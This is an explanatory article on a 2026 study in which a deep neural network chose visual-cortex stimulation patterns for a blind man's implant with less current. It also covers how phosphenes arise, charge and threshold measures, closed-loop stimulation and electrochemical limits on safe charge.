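# Lower stimulation current in the 2026 AI vision implant study and what it means for brain implants for the blind

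## How a brain implant produces spots of light, and what its current measures

A cortical visual prosthesis is an implant that bypasses the eyes and optic nerves and stimulates the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. The person sees spots of light rather than regaining ordinary sight, and engineers try to arrange the spots into useful patterns. Every spot requires an electric current in the brain. According to UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*, a deep-learning model in 2026 found stimulation patterns for one blind man that came closer to the intended brain activity than conventional methods did, and used less current. How much this reduction matters depends on what the current does in the brain and on which of several related quantities was reduced.

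### From the eye to a spot of light

In ordinary sight, the retina, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, converts light into neural signals. The optic nerve carries these signals to the brain, which forms an image from them. Around half of the human brain is involved in visual perception, according to Laws (2026) in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*. Damage anywhere along this path from eye to brain can cause blindness. Unlike a retinal implant, a cortical prosthesis does not need a working optic nerve. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Advances in neuroprostheses* that it may suit most forms of acquired blindness except those caused by injury to the cortex itself.

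Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical impulses. A current from a nearby electrode can set off the same impulses, and the effect is reversible (Cicmil and Krug, 2015, *Playing the electric light orchestra*). When the neurons are in the visual cortex, the person sees a spot or shape of light, called a phosphene, although no light has entered the eye. Neurosurgeons discovered this effect while probing the brains of awake patients, and their discovery prompted attempts at a prosthesis in the 1960s and 1970s (Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues, 2021, *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses*).

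*The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* (Brindley and Lewin, 1968) describes one of those early implants, in a 52-year-old blind patient. Its electrodes lay against the back of the right half of the brain and were controlled by radio. A single electrode commonly produced one very small white spot at a constant place in the left half of the visual field, though some produced several spots or a small cloud. The spots moved with the patient's voluntary eye movements. They usually vanished as soon as stimulation stopped, but after strong stimulation they sometimes lingered for up to two minutes.

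The same patient likened one phosphene to a star in the sky and another to half a matchstick at arm's length, according to Cicmil and Krug's review. Later volunteers have also described small, simple shapes, but some reported no colour while others reported vivid reds, blues and greens.

A phosphene appears in a consistent place because the visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of cortex represent neighbouring places in the world. Designers of prostheses rely on this map, which holds at a coarse scale. If it were exact down to a fraction of a millimetre, a row of electrodes would produce a row of phosphenes, and an engineer could use the electrodes like pixels on a screen. But Beauchamp and colleagues point out that electrodes along one column of an array in a blind woman did not produce phosphenes in an orderly line. They suggest that the current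 may excite passing nerve fibres that lead elsewhere or activate neurons that suppress their neighbours, and that a blind person has no visible reference point for reporting a phosphene's position.

### The parts of a cortical visual prosthesis

A camera, usually on a pair of glasses, films the scene. A processor reduces the picture to a pattern simple enough for a few dozen or a few hundred electrodes to convey. A stimulator converts the pattern into electrical pulses, which the electrodes deliver to the brain.

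The woman with the disorderly phosphenes took part in a trial in Elche, Spain. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021, *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*) gave her a Utah array, a small grid of about 100 penetrating electrodes. She was 57 and had perceived no light for 16 years. The electrodes were 1.5 mm long, and the array covered a patch of cortex less than 4 mm across. A cable ran from the array to a connector on her skull. The processor imitated some of a healthy retina's filtering by picking out salient features of the camera image, and it adjusted the strength of the pulses to make phosphenes brighter or dimmer. The stimulator could drive only 16 electrodes at once.

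*The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* (Stephan, Troyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chicago team's wireless implant, made up of separate stimulators that are 5 mm wide and have 16 electrodes each. A coil outside the head powers the stimulators, so they need no implanted battery. The system calculates where each phosphene lies within the camera's view and activates the matching electrodes if the image there is brighter than a set level. It updates the list of active electrodes about 20 times a second. The third recipient, whose operation Rush University Medical Center announced in October 2026, has 34 stimulators with a total of 544 electrodes.

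Although that number is large for the field, it is very small for a picture. Laws reports that the Chicago team compares the result to looking at the world through the holes of a colander. Users cannot recognise faces or read with the device, and it does not replace a cane or a guide dog. Its makers want it to help with tasks that need some visual guidance.

### Pulses, charge and threshold

A stimulator sends pulses instead of a steady current, and each pulse has two phases. In the first, current flows one way for a few hundred microseconds (millionths of a second) and makes nearby neurons fire. In the second, an equal current flows the other way and removes the charge. Without that reversal, charge would build up at the electrode, where it can produce toxic chemicals and corrode the metal, according to *A Fully Integrated, Power-Efficient, 0.07–2.08 mA, High-Voltage Neural Stimulator*.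 Reversing the current too soon can keep the neurons from firing, so designers leave a short gap between the phases. The Spanish team used 170-microsecond phases with a 60-microsecond gap.

Stimulators usually deliver pulses in trains. The Spanish team's standard train had 50 pulses at 300 per second and lasted a sixth of a second.

Current is the strength of the pulse, the rate at which charge flows. For electrodes inside the cortex the convenient unit is the microampere (µA), a millionth of an ampere. Charge per phase is the amount of charge that flows during one half of the pulse:

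charge per phase = current × duration of the phase

Stephan and colleagues used some trains with a current of 60 µA and phases of 200 µs. Each phase carried 60 µA × 0.2 ms = 12 nanocoulombs (nC, billionths of a coulomb). The second phase removed the 12 nC delivered by the first, so the net charge was zero, although charge had crossed the electrode's surface twice.

Researchers often quote charge instead of current because a longer pulse needs less current to make a neuron fire. Different currents can deliver the same charge if their pulses differ in length. *A nonlinear relationship of evoked responses following charge-balanced single-pulse electrical stimulation* used pulses of 10 milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere) for 50 µs, 6.2 mA for 80 µs and 4.2 mA for 120 µs, and each delivered about 500 nC. Its electrodes were much larger than those of a Utah array.

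Lowering the current reduces the charge by the same proportion only if the phase duration stays the same. If a team lengthens the pulse to lower the current, it could deliver more charge than before. Fernández and colleagues found that producing a phosphene in their participant took similar amounts of charge with phases of 100 and 170 µs, but significantly more with phases of 400 and 800 µs.

Charge density is the charge per phase divided by the electrode's surface area. In the Spanish trial, the average charge needed for a phosphene was 11.2 nC, and the average density was 374 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). Dividing the charge by the density gives an exposed tip area of about 3,000 square micrometres, and 12 nC through the same tip would give 400 µC/cm². The true densities were probably lower, because the team had coated the tips with iridium oxide, whose rough surface has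 far more area than a smooth tip of the same size.

The threshold is the current at which a person reports a phosphene on a chosen share of trials. The Spanish team used 50% and the Chicago team used 63%. Reaching 63% takes more current on any given electrode, so the two teams' thresholds are not strictly comparable.

To find a threshold quickly, Fernández and colleagues started at 1 µA and doubled the current, up to a maximum of 128 µA, until the woman saw something. They then narrowed the range between the last current she had missed and the first she had detected. One trial in ten was a sham with no current. The shams were necessary because she also saw phosphenes that no electrode had caused, as many blind people do. She needed about two months of practice to tell the two kinds apart. In a separate test after that, she detected 947 of 1,000 real stimuli and reported a phosphene in 23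 of 500 shams.

Of the 96 electrodes, 88 produced phosphenes. Their average threshold was 66.8 µA, but individual thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 µA, so the average is a poor guide to any one electrode. Even on a single electrode, the same current doesn't always produce a phosphene. In one series, the team sent the same 78 µA train through the same electrode ten times. The neurons around it fired more each time, but the woman saw a phosphene only on the last four. Because of this variability, Beauchamp and colleagues suggested that a prosthesis may need closed-loop stimulation, in which the device records brain activity and adjusts the pulses in response.

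A working device also has to run above threshold, because a phosphene that appears only half the time is of little use. When Stephan and colleagues used several electrodes together, they set the current on each to the same multiple of its own threshold, for example 1.8 times.

"Less current" can also mean either less through each electrode or less in total. When the Spanish team stimulated four neighbouring electrodes at once, the average threshold fell 28%, from 66.8 to 48.0 µA per electrode. But together the four passed 192 µA into the same small patch of cortex, nearly three times as much as a single electrode at its threshold.

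### Surface electrodes and electrodes inside the cortex

Brindley and Lewin's electrodes lay on the surface of the brain, as do the 60 electrodes of Orion, a more recent implant from the American company Second Sight. Surface arrays are simpler to implant and can cover a broad area, according to *Advances in artificial vision systems*. Intracortical electrodes, such as those used in Spain and Chicago, are fine needles that penetrate the cortex and end among the neurons they are meant to excite.

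Intracortical electrodes generally need a tenth or less of the current that surface electrodes need. In the studies that Cicmil and Krug compared, surface electrodes typically produced phosphenes at 1 to 5 mA, and intracortical thresholds were 10 to 100 times lower. Fernández and colleagues report a difference of 100 to 1,000 times, but their own measurements support a smaller one, because 1 to 5 mA is 15 to 75 times their average threshold.

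Surface electrodes also have to be large. Hayashida, Kameda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies* that contacts millimetres wide reduce the risk that such strong currents will split water into gases at the metal. A large contact excites a large volume of cortex, which limits how finely a surface array can place its phosphenes. Orion's electrodes sit 3 mm apart, compared with 0.4 mm in the Utah array, where some neighbouring pairs still gave the Spanish participant two separate spots.

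An intracortical electrode delivers far less charge than a surface electrode but concentrates it far more. A round surface contact 2 mm across, driven at 1 mA with phases of 200 µs, delivers 200 nC per phase, about 17 times the 12 nC of the intracortical example. But the contact spreads that charge over roughly a thousand times the area, so the charge density is about 6 µC/cm² instead of 400. The usual rules for safe stimulation therefore take account of both charge per phase and charge density. Intracortical electrodes also have to pierce the tissue, which causes damage that a smaller current does not reduce, and He and colleagues warn that implanting many of them can lead to lasting inflammation and scarring.

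### What a smaller current might bring

The largest reduction in stimulation current has already come from using intracortical electrodes. Further reductions would start from tens of microamperes, and researchers hope they will bring three benefits.

Whether a lower current makes stimulation safer depends on how close the original current was to causing harm, and on whether the danger comes from the current at each electrode tip or from the total. Beauchamp and colleagues consider 1 mA through a single surface electrode of little concern, but they warn that the same current through dozens of electrodes at once could injure tissue and change cortical activity in unwanted ways. The main fear is seizures. Intracortical currents are much smaller, but Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that they also add up when many electrodes are used together.

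A smaller current may do little to make the electrodes last longer if the pulses already stay within the range in which the reactions at the metal reverse themselves. Corrosion depends mainly on the charge that the second phase of each pulse fails to recover, according to *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation*. Electrodes also fail for reasons unrelated to charge. In *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind*, Schmidt, Bak and colleagues (1996) placed 38 separate microelectrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman and obtained phosphenes from 34, but many of the electrodes broke early in the experiment.

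A lower current could also make more electrodes usable. An electrode is usable if it still works, produces a phosphene within safety limits, and can operate together with others. Lowering the current could bring electrodes with high thresholds within those limits, or let a device drive more electrodes at once without raising the total current. In the Spanish trial, though, only eight of the 96 electrodes failed to produce a phosphene below the 128 µA ceiling, and the stimulator's design limited it to 16 electrodes at a time, which a lower current would not have changed.

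## The 2026 experiment in one blind man

The 2026 study used an implant that a blind man in Spain already had, and changed how a computer chose the current for each electrode. Any reduction in current therefore came from the choice of stimulation pattern, not from better electrodes or a better position in the brain.

According to Vazquez (2026), in *Prótesis oculares mucho mejores gracias a la inteligencia artificial*, the *Neuron* paper is titled "Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex". This description comes from university announcements and press reports, which explain the method fairly well but omit most of the measurements.

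### One man, one array, about four months

Pehuén Moure of ETH Zurich, Jacob Granley of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Fabrizio Grani of Miguel Hernández University in Elche led the work, which was part of a wider feasibility trial in Spain. According to Herrick (2026), in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain*, the participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight through a traumatic brain injury. He had a 96-channel array in his visual cortex, and the trial required its removal after six months. In 2024, members of a UCSB laboratory led by Michael Beyeler, one of the study's supervisors, travelled to Elche to test their computational method on him.

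The array's electrodes could both deliver pulses and record the small voltage changes that nearby neurons produce, so each trial gave the team the pattern they had sent and the response that followed. The man also said whether he had seen a phosphene, and in some experiments he described its shape, size, brightness and colour.

Miguel Hernández University's *When technology begins to see* describes the Elche group's earlier study of two-way implants, published in 2025, with arrays of 100 microelectrodes in two people who had lost their sight. Eduardo Fernández, who led that study, stated in *These findings represent an encouraging step toward developing a visual neuroprosthesis* that his team could tell from neural activity whether a stimulus would produce a perception, and could estimate its brightness and the number of separate spots. The 2026 study added a way to start from a desired response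 and work out a whole pattern of currents that would produce it. DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese press account and the source of most of the published figures, calls this the first such demonstration with an implant in the visual cortex of an awake person.

### A network that predicts the response

Teams usually calibrate an implant by testing its electrodes one at a time and asking the person what they see. That works for single electrodes, but it gives little idea of what several will do together, because they interact. No volunteer could test every combination, since an array of 96 electrodes has 4,560 possible pairs and 142,880 groups of three, and the current on each electrode can also vary.

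The team sampled some of the possibilities and used a deep neural network to estimate the rest. A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. DeepTech reports that the researchers recorded responses to 5,818 random and 484 structured patterns on several electrodes, over 26 experimental days across about four months. They tested roughly 240 patterns on each experimental day, on average.

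Each example had three parts: the activity of the cortex immediately before stimulation, the pattern of currents, and the evoked response, meaning the activity that the array recorded afterwards. The network took the first two as its input and produced a prediction of the third:

predicted response = *f*(pattern of currents, activity just before)

Here *f* stands for the whole network. During training, a program compares each prediction with the recorded response and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can estimate the response to patterns the man has never received. Engineers call this a forward model because it goes from cause to effect, as the physical process does.

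The activity before the pulse has to be an input because the cortex does not respond the same way to the same current each time, as the woman in the earlier Spanish trial found. A model given only the currents would make the same prediction for every repetition of a pattern, so at best it could predict the average response. Adding the preceding activity lets the prediction change with the state of the cortex.

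Responses also drift over longer periods. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that in the same woman, the slow components of the recorded signal stayed stable over six months while the power of the fast components gradually declined. A network trained only on data from the first few weeks might therefore do worse in the fourth month. The team collected data across the whole period, which should help, but a prosthesis for daily use would presumably need new data from time to time.

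DeepTech reports that the network has about 1.2 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, or around 190 for every pattern in the data. With so many, a network can come close to memorising its examples, so a good fit to the training data would prove little. Its performance on patterns it has not met before matters more, and the researchers tested this by sending the network's new patterns to the man's cortex and recording what happened.

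An earlier study shows why such a model is useful. In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) stimulated pieces of macaque and rat retina in a dish with an array of 512 electrodes. They judged it too difficult to model what many electrodes do at once, because the effects of simultaneous currents do not simply add up. Instead, they tested each electrode alone at 40 current levels between 0.1 and 4 µA and recorded how often each cell fired. Their program then built up an image from a rapid sequence of these single-electrode pulses, on the assumption that the brain would blend them.

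The method reconstructed test images better than the fixed conversion from brightness to current that existing retinal implants use. But there was still a gap of more than 40% between its error and the error the team calculated for perfect control over every cell. Shah and colleagues suggested that stimulating through several electrodes at once, in calibrated patterns, could narrow the gap. The 2026 study attempted this harder task in the cortex of a living person and relied on the network to learn the interactions between electrodes from examples.

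### Running the prediction backwards

A prosthesis designer starts with the desired response and has to find currents that will produce it, which is the reverse of what a forward model does. The team found such currents in two ways.

One was a gradient search. It starts with a pattern of currents, and the forward model predicts the response. The program measures how far this prediction is from the target, then calculates how a slight change in each electrode's current would affect that distance. These slopes, one for each electrode, make up the gradient. The program adjusts all the currents by a small step that reduces the distance, and repeats this until the prediction is as close to the target as it can get. The trial and error happens in the computer, and the man receives only the final pattern. DeepTech reports that the search took about 10 to 20 seconds for each target.

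The other method used a second neural network, which the team trained to solve the inverse problem by taking a target response and producing a pattern of currents directly, without a search. According to DeepTech, this inverse network needed about 50 microseconds per pattern and was slightly less accurate than the gradient search. Some loss of accuracy is expected because the gradient search can keep refining its answer for one target, while the inverse network has to produce a reasonable answer for any target in a single pass.

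Of the two methods, only the inverse network is fast enough for a working prosthesis. The Chicago implant updates its active electrodes about every 50 milliseconds. A 10-second search would take as long as about 200 updates, while the inverse network would need only a thousandth of the time between updates.

A 10-second search is also a problem if the pattern is meant to suit the brain's momentary state, because the activity the search started from is 10 seconds old by the end. The search could still adjust for slow changes, such as those from one day to the next, but only a much faster method could respond to rhythms that rise and fall several times a second.

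Both methods depend on the forward model. If the model wrongly predicts an excellent response from some combination of electrodes, a search may choose that combination. Matching the target closely also doesn't by itself keep the currents low. An engineer has to cap each current or add a penalty that treats high currents as a kind of error. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the Elche team used such a penalty, so the lower current could have been partly a design goal or just a by-product of matching the target more closely.

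Software that picks its own stimulation currents needs external limits. *Poster Abstracts* (2026), from The Brain and the Chip conference in Elche in October 2026, lists a poster by Marta Gea Ponce on hardware-enforced safety limits for machine-learning-driven stimulation inside the cortex.

### Accuracy, current and what the man saw

When the researchers sent the model's patterns to the man's cortex, the recorded activity matched the targets more closely than with the other approaches, and the patterns used less current. All the accounts report this, but none gives the size of the reduction in current.

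They also do not specify whether the current decreased per electrode or in total. The current per electrode can fall while the total rises, as happened when the earlier Spanish participant received current through four neighbouring electrodes at once.

Herrick compares the model with "the other approaches" and UCSB Computer Science with conventional ones, but neither describes them. If the comparison method ignored interactions between electrodes, it may have sent far more current than it needed to, and almost any sensible correction would have reduced the current. A comparison with a careful human expert who had spent weeks tuning the same array would be a much harder test.

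The study's other main result was that the activity the array recorded after stimulation was a better indicator of what the man reported than the stimulation settings were. This held for the features he described, including the shape, size, brightness and colour of the phosphenes.

The recordings were a better predictor than the stimulation settings, and the extra information more probably came from the neurons than from electrical artefacts. A stimulation pulse is far larger than the signals of neurons, and it leaves an artefact in the recording. But the artefact depends on the current that caused it, so it carries little information that is not already in the settings.

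It is harder to judge how much extra information the recorded response contained. A program that predicts perception from the settings has to learn how dozens of currents combine from a limited number of the man's reports. In the recorded response, the cortex has already combined them. Some of the advantage may therefore come from an easier learning problem, and that part would shrink with more reports. A device that has to work with limited data would benefit either way.

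DeepTech goes further than the universities by claiming that the method makes perception more stable. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) mentions day-to-day stability only as a hope for future prostheses. Beyeler says such a device "cannot rely on a fixed recipe" and has to adapt to the individual brain. The more cautious version seems safer to rely on. During the experiments, the man still saw only spots and simple shapes, not objects or text.

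### Why the patterns may have needed less current

The announcements do not explain the saving. The possibilities that follow are inferences from how the method works and from related research.

Producing the target brain activity more accurately may by itself reduce the current. In an invented example, 10 µA through either of two neighbouring electrodes raises activity by 10 units at its own site and by 4 units at the other, and the target is 10 units at both. A method that treats the electrodes as independent will send 10 µA through each and produce 14 units at each site, overshooting the target by 40%. A method that allows for the interaction will reach the target with about 7.1 µA through each electrode, which is 29% less current.

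This would explain why accuracy rose as current fell, but only where electrodes reinforce one another. Stimulation can also activate neurons that suppress their neighbours. If two electrodes weakened each other's effect, a method that ignored the interaction would set the current too low, and a model that accounted for it would have to raise the current. The net reduction in current in the experiment would then depend on which kind of interaction was more common among the man's electrodes.

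A model can also shift current to the electrodes that use it most effectively. Thresholds varied widely across the earlier Spanish participant's array, so replacing an insensitive electrode with a sensitive one nearby may reduce the current considerably, provided the response is much the same. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' program could identify the most effective electrodes in the retina, and they expected that using only those would substantially lower an implant's power consumption.

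Alternatively, the model may have spread the current over more electrodes, which would lower the current at each one and possibly raise the total.

The remaining possibility is that the model made use of the brain's state. If the cortex is more excitable at some moments, a smaller current at those moments could produce the same response. Grani and Fernández argued for something similar four years before the *Neuron* paper.

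### The group's earlier case for closed-loop stimulation

Most visual prostheses are open-loop, meaning the camera image determines the pulses and the device doesn't adjust them to the brain's response. In *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex*, Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) argued that closed-loop stimulation could reduce the charge a prosthesis needs, and illustrated this with preliminary recordings from blind volunteers.

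Finding the threshold of each electrode takes a long time and relies on the user's answers, and because thresholds can change, the user may have to repeat the process many times. Grani and colleagues proposed estimating thresholds from neural recordings instead. In one example, neural activity after stimulation increased once the current was strong enough for the volunteer to see a phosphene, which in that case was 40 µA. For a single electrode, they plotted the chance of perception against currents from 0 to 140 µA, and the curve based on neural signals was practically indistinguishable from the one based on the volunteer's reports.

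In the proposed procedure, the device sends a train of pulses at a low starting current and records for up to a second. If the recording shows the signs of a perception, the device stores that current as the threshold. If not, it raises the current by a fixed step and tries again. Larger steps make the search faster but the result less precise. Starting near the last known threshold saves time.

This might save charge. If, hypothetically, an electrode's threshold varied between 30 and 50 µA, a fixed current would have to stay above 50 µA to be reliable, while a device that kept measuring could drop to a little over 30 µA when conditions allowed. The 40 µA example shows that a recording can be used to tell when the current is sufficient, in a volunteer who could confirm it, but it does not demonstrate a saving. Grani and colleagues noted that the most reliable signs of perception still had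 to be found.

The other part of their argument is that a device might need less charge if it waited for the right moment to stimulate. Large groups of neurons near an electrode produce a slow, rhythmic voltage called the local field potential. Experiments in rats, and others that used magnetic pulses on sighted people, suggested that the strength of a stimulus's effect depends on when in this rhythm it arrives. At the time, nobody had tested this with electrodes inside the human visual cortex.

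To time the pulses, the program records one second of signal and keeps only rhythms between 4 and 15 cycles per second. It then predicts how the wave will continue, because the phase at the end of a recording is hard to determine without knowing what comes next. From this it estimates the current phase, and it releases the pulses only if the phase is right. On signals from a blind volunteer's visual cortex, the error was about 20 degrees either way, which is between 5 and 6 milliseconds for a rhythm of 10 cycles per second.

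But the Spanish team's standard train lasts a sixth of a second, longer than a full cycle of such a rhythm. Even if the device timed the start of the train, the later pulses would arrive at every phase. Waiting for the favourable phase also slows the device. As Grani and colleagues pointed out, that phase comes only about every 100 milliseconds, which would limit the prosthesis to roughly ten images a second, and different electrodes may favour different phases.

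They also warned about power use. A portable prosthesis has to run for at least a day on its battery, and researchers often record neural signals at 30,000 measurements per second. With 96 channels, the device would have to process almost 2.9 million measurements per second on top of its usual work, so it could use more power overall even if it stimulates with less current. The extra power needed depends heavily on which signal the device uses. Tracking a rhythm of 10 cycles per second takes far fewer measurements than tracking the firing of individual neurons. Slow signals also tend to last, whereas the number of neurons whose firing an implanted electrode can reliably detect falls over time.

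Recording during stimulation is also difficult. The artefact can overload the amplifier, and no later processing can then recover the neural signal, so the device may have to discard whatever it recorded during the pulses. If the amplifier does not overload, Grani and colleagues suggested separating the artefact from neural activity by how each changes with current. The artefact should grow in proportion to the current, while activity connected with perception should begin to rise only above the threshold.

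The 2026 experiment put part of this programme into practice. The network used the activity before each pulse and learned from the responses afterwards. It was closed-loop in a broader sense than the 2022 proposals because it selected whole patterns across the array, rather than adjusting only the strength or timing of one pulse train. For the same reason, the lower current in 2026 does not confirm the argument about timing. Finding out how much the brain's state contributed would require comparing patterns from the full model with patterns from a version that had no access to the preceding activity.

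### Reaching a neural target, seeing a phosphene and avoiding damage

The team reduced the current needed to bring recorded activity close to a target, which is a different measurement from the current needed to see a phosphene. To show that the method lowers the threshold for seeing, researchers would have to reduce the current step by step with both the model's patterns and conventional ones, mix in sham trials, and compare the currents at which the person reports a phosphene equally often. The published accounts describe no such comparison.

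The current needed to reach a target response could fall without lowering the man's threshold for seeing something, because the target might lie well above that threshold. A response might also match its target closely at the electrodes and still produce a different perception, because the array records from a patch of cortex a few millimetres across and perception involves much more of the brain. Grani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even if stimulation reproduced the activity that a natural image causes in the visual cortex, there would be no guarantee that the person would see that image, particularly after years without sight. Recorded activity does predict perception fairly well, which makes such targets more promising, though predicting perception is a weaker requirement than controlling it.

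Less current might do less damage to the tissue and the electrodes, and might lower the risk of seizures, but the study could hardly have detected these effects. The same man received both the model's patterns and the comparison patterns through the same array, so nobody could have attributed damage to his cortex or electrodes, or the lack of it, to either set of patterns.

The man also received little stimulation compared with what a device for daily use would deliver. DeepTech counts 6,302 patterns. If each lasted a sixth of a second, like the standard train in the earlier Spanish trial, they would add up to less than 18 minutes. The man had other sessions as well, and the trains may have been a different length, but someone who wore a prosthesis for a few hours a day would pass that total on the first day. Most of the patterns were random ones for collecting data, so they did not use the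 model's lower currents. The array was due to be removed after six months, so its long-term safety and stability are unknown, as DeepTech says.

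## What theory and bench tests say about safe charge

The 2026 experiment could not show whether smaller currents reduce damage to the cortex or the electrodes, so estimates have to come from electrochemistry, tests of electrodes in salt water, and rules of thumb derived from animal experiments. Most of these set limits on charge, so a lower current helps only to the extent that it lowers the charge.

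### How charge passes from metal to tissue

Electrons carry the current in a metal electrode, while dissolved ions such as sodium and chloride carry it in the tissue. The current has to change carriers at the electrode's surface, which can happen in two ways, according to *Implantable Self‐Powered Systems for Electrical Stimulation Medical Devices*.

In capacitive transfer, electrons stay in the metal. When the stimulator makes the electrode negative, positive ions gather in a thin layer against it. They drift away when the second phase reverses the current. This causes no chemical change, but a small, smooth tip can hold only a little charge this way.

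In faradaic transfer, electrons cross the electrode surface and cause a chemical reaction. The second phase can undo some of these reactions because their products stay on the electrode. This happens in iridium oxide coatings, where the iridium atoms gain and lose electrons while ions move in and out of the coating to balance the charge (Frederick, Shih and colleagues, 2022, *Chronic stability of activated iridium oxide film voltage transients*). In other reactions, the products escape or the second phase cannot convert them back. These irreversible reactions can degrade the electrode and expose cells to toxic substances, according to *PEDOT:PSS-coated platinum electrodes for neural stimulation*.

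The reactions that occur depend mainly on the voltage between the electrode and the fluid around it. During a pulse, charge builds up at the electrode's surface and pushes this voltage away from its resting value. If the voltage moves far enough, water molecules split. A negative electrode then produces hydrogen and makes the fluid more alkaline, while a positive one produces oxygen and makes the fluid more acidic.

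Engineers call the range between these two points the water window. For platinum-iridium, the usual alloy in implants, it runs from −0.6 to +0.8 volts against a standard reference electrode (*Quantification of safe operation conditions for large-area platinum-iridium electrodes in neurostimulation application*). Researchers use the same range for iridium oxide. As the voltage grows, the first irreversible reaction they observe is typically the splitting of water, according to *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces*. Voltages outside the window can also damage the electrode. An iridium oxide coating can peel off at voltages negative enough to split water, and platinum can dissolve at positive ones.

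An electrode can cause chemical reactions even at voltages inside the water window. In *Shattering the Water Window*, Ehlich, Vašíček and colleagues (2024) placed tiny chemical sensors next to a platinum-iridium electrode and varied its voltage. Even mildly negative voltages used up nearby oxygen. Positive voltages turned chloride into hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach, in amounts that could kill cells under some conditions. In a protein-rich fluid closer to that of the body, the electrode caused some reaction at essentially every voltage. But the team held each voltage steady, for 30 minutes when measuring dissolved metal, whereas one phase of a stimulation pulse lasts a fraction of a millisecond. They left pulses for later work. Their results are a reason to treat the window's edge as approximate, but they do not show that ordinary pulses produce harmful amounts of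 hypochlorite.

### The charge limits of platinum and iridium oxide

The charge-injection limit is the largest charge density that one phase can deliver without moving the electrode's voltage outside the water window. To measure it, engineers raise the current in steps and record the voltage. They subtract the part that drives current through the fluid's resistance, which vanishes when the current stops. The limit is the charge density at which the remaining voltage reaches the edge of the window.

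The commonly quoted limit for platinum-iridium is 50 to 150 µC/cm² (*In vitro biocompatibility evaluation of functional electrically stimulating microelectrodes on primary glia*). The limit for penetrating electrodes may be much lower. The uncoated platinum-iridium electrodes in *In vivo comparison of the charge densities required to evoke motor responses* had limits of 23 µC/cm² on the bench and 18 µC/cm² in living tissue. A single pulse of 50 µA with 100 µs phases (5 nC per phase) pushed one of them outside the water window, the voltage range in which water does not break down.

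Iridium oxide tolerates far more charge. Stump, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Improved electrode stimulation stability of Utah arrays*, measured average charge limits of 667 and 1,095 µC/cm² on two Utah arrays with the manufacturer's standard coating. They call these values low but typical.

Those figures come from bench tests, and much of the advantage can disappear in the brain. Nguyen, Sturgill and colleagues (2026), in *Electrochemical characterization and chronic stability of Utah electrode arrays for intracortical microstimulation*, put small Utah arrays with iridium oxide tips into the cortex of four rats. Seven weeks later, the charge-injection limit was about 81% lower than in saline. It declined further before levelling off. If Stump and colleagues' arrays lost the same share, their limits would fall to about 130 to 210 µC/cm², not far above the figure usually quoted for platinum.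 This estimate is rough because the two teams used different tips and measuring circuits. But Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier rat experiment in which only 10 to 35% of Utah electrodes could deliver 4 nC, or 100 µC/cm², within the voltage limits.

Engineers can recover some of this without changing the current. The Chicago implant holds its electrodes at +0.6 volts between pulses, so their voltage can fall by 1.2 volts during the first, negative phase before it reaches the lower edge of the window.

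### Shannon's rule

Staying within the water window protects the electrode and prevents the worst chemistry, but tissue may suffer for other reasons, such as neurons firing too hard for too long. The best-known rule for tissue damage is a formula that R. V. Shannon published in 1992:

k = log₁₀(charge density) + log₁₀(charge per phase)

Charge density is in µC/cm² and charge is in microcoulombs (1 µC is 1,000 nanocoulombs). Stimulation is likely to cause damage if k exceeds a limit between 1.5 and 2.0, and many researchers use 1.85. Because k is the sum of the logarithms of charge density and charge, a limit on k is also a limit on their product. When the limit on k is 1.85, the product can be at most about 71.

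For a round electrode, the rule can also be written as a limit on current, as in *Postsurgical Pathologies Associated with Intradural Electrical Stimulation in the Central Nervous System*:

largest current = (diameter ÷ (2 × phase duration)) × √(π × 10ᵏ)

The result is in microamperes when the diameter is in centimetres and the duration is in seconds. A surface contact 2 mm across with 200 µs phases could carry about 7.5 mA, well above the 1 to 5 mA at which surface electrodes typically produce phosphenes. Doubling the phase duration halves the permitted current, and doubling the contact's diameter doubles it, even though the area quadruples.

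Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024) recount in *NeurostimML* that Shannon based the formula on experiments with cats. The electrodes lay outside the cortex and had areas from 0.01 to 0.5 cm². The tip of an intracortical electrode has an area of about 3,000 square micrometres (µm²), over 300 times smaller than the smallest of them. Extrapolated to a tip of that size, the formula gives a limit of 46 nC per phase, or 230 µA for 200 µs.

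That allows far too much charge. McCreery, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Configuring intracortical microelectrode arrays and stimulus parameters to minimize neuron loss* that cats lost neurons around penetrating electrodes at 8 nC per phase. That charge corresponds to a k of only 0.5 for the smaller of the two tip sizes tested.

The form of the rule is also wrong for such small tips. McCreery and colleagues varied charge and charge density separately and found that neuron loss rose with charge but had no significant link to charge density. This may be because current spreads out from a tiny tip as if from a point, so a neuron 100 µm away receives nearly the same current whether the tip is small or very small. The tip's size affects the chemistry at its surface but has little effect on how many neurons the pulse excites. McCreery and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the loss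 was prolonged overactivity of the neurons rather than chemistry.

The formula may be too strict for larger electrodes with a good coating. The developers of Barostim Neo, an implant for a nerve in the neck, calculated a limit of about 90 µC/cm² for an uncoated disc 1 mm across. Their iridium oxide electrodes caused no stimulation damage in living tissue at up to 255 µC/cm², according to *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*. One theory is that the damage in the older experiments came partly from dissolved platinum, which a coating would prevent.

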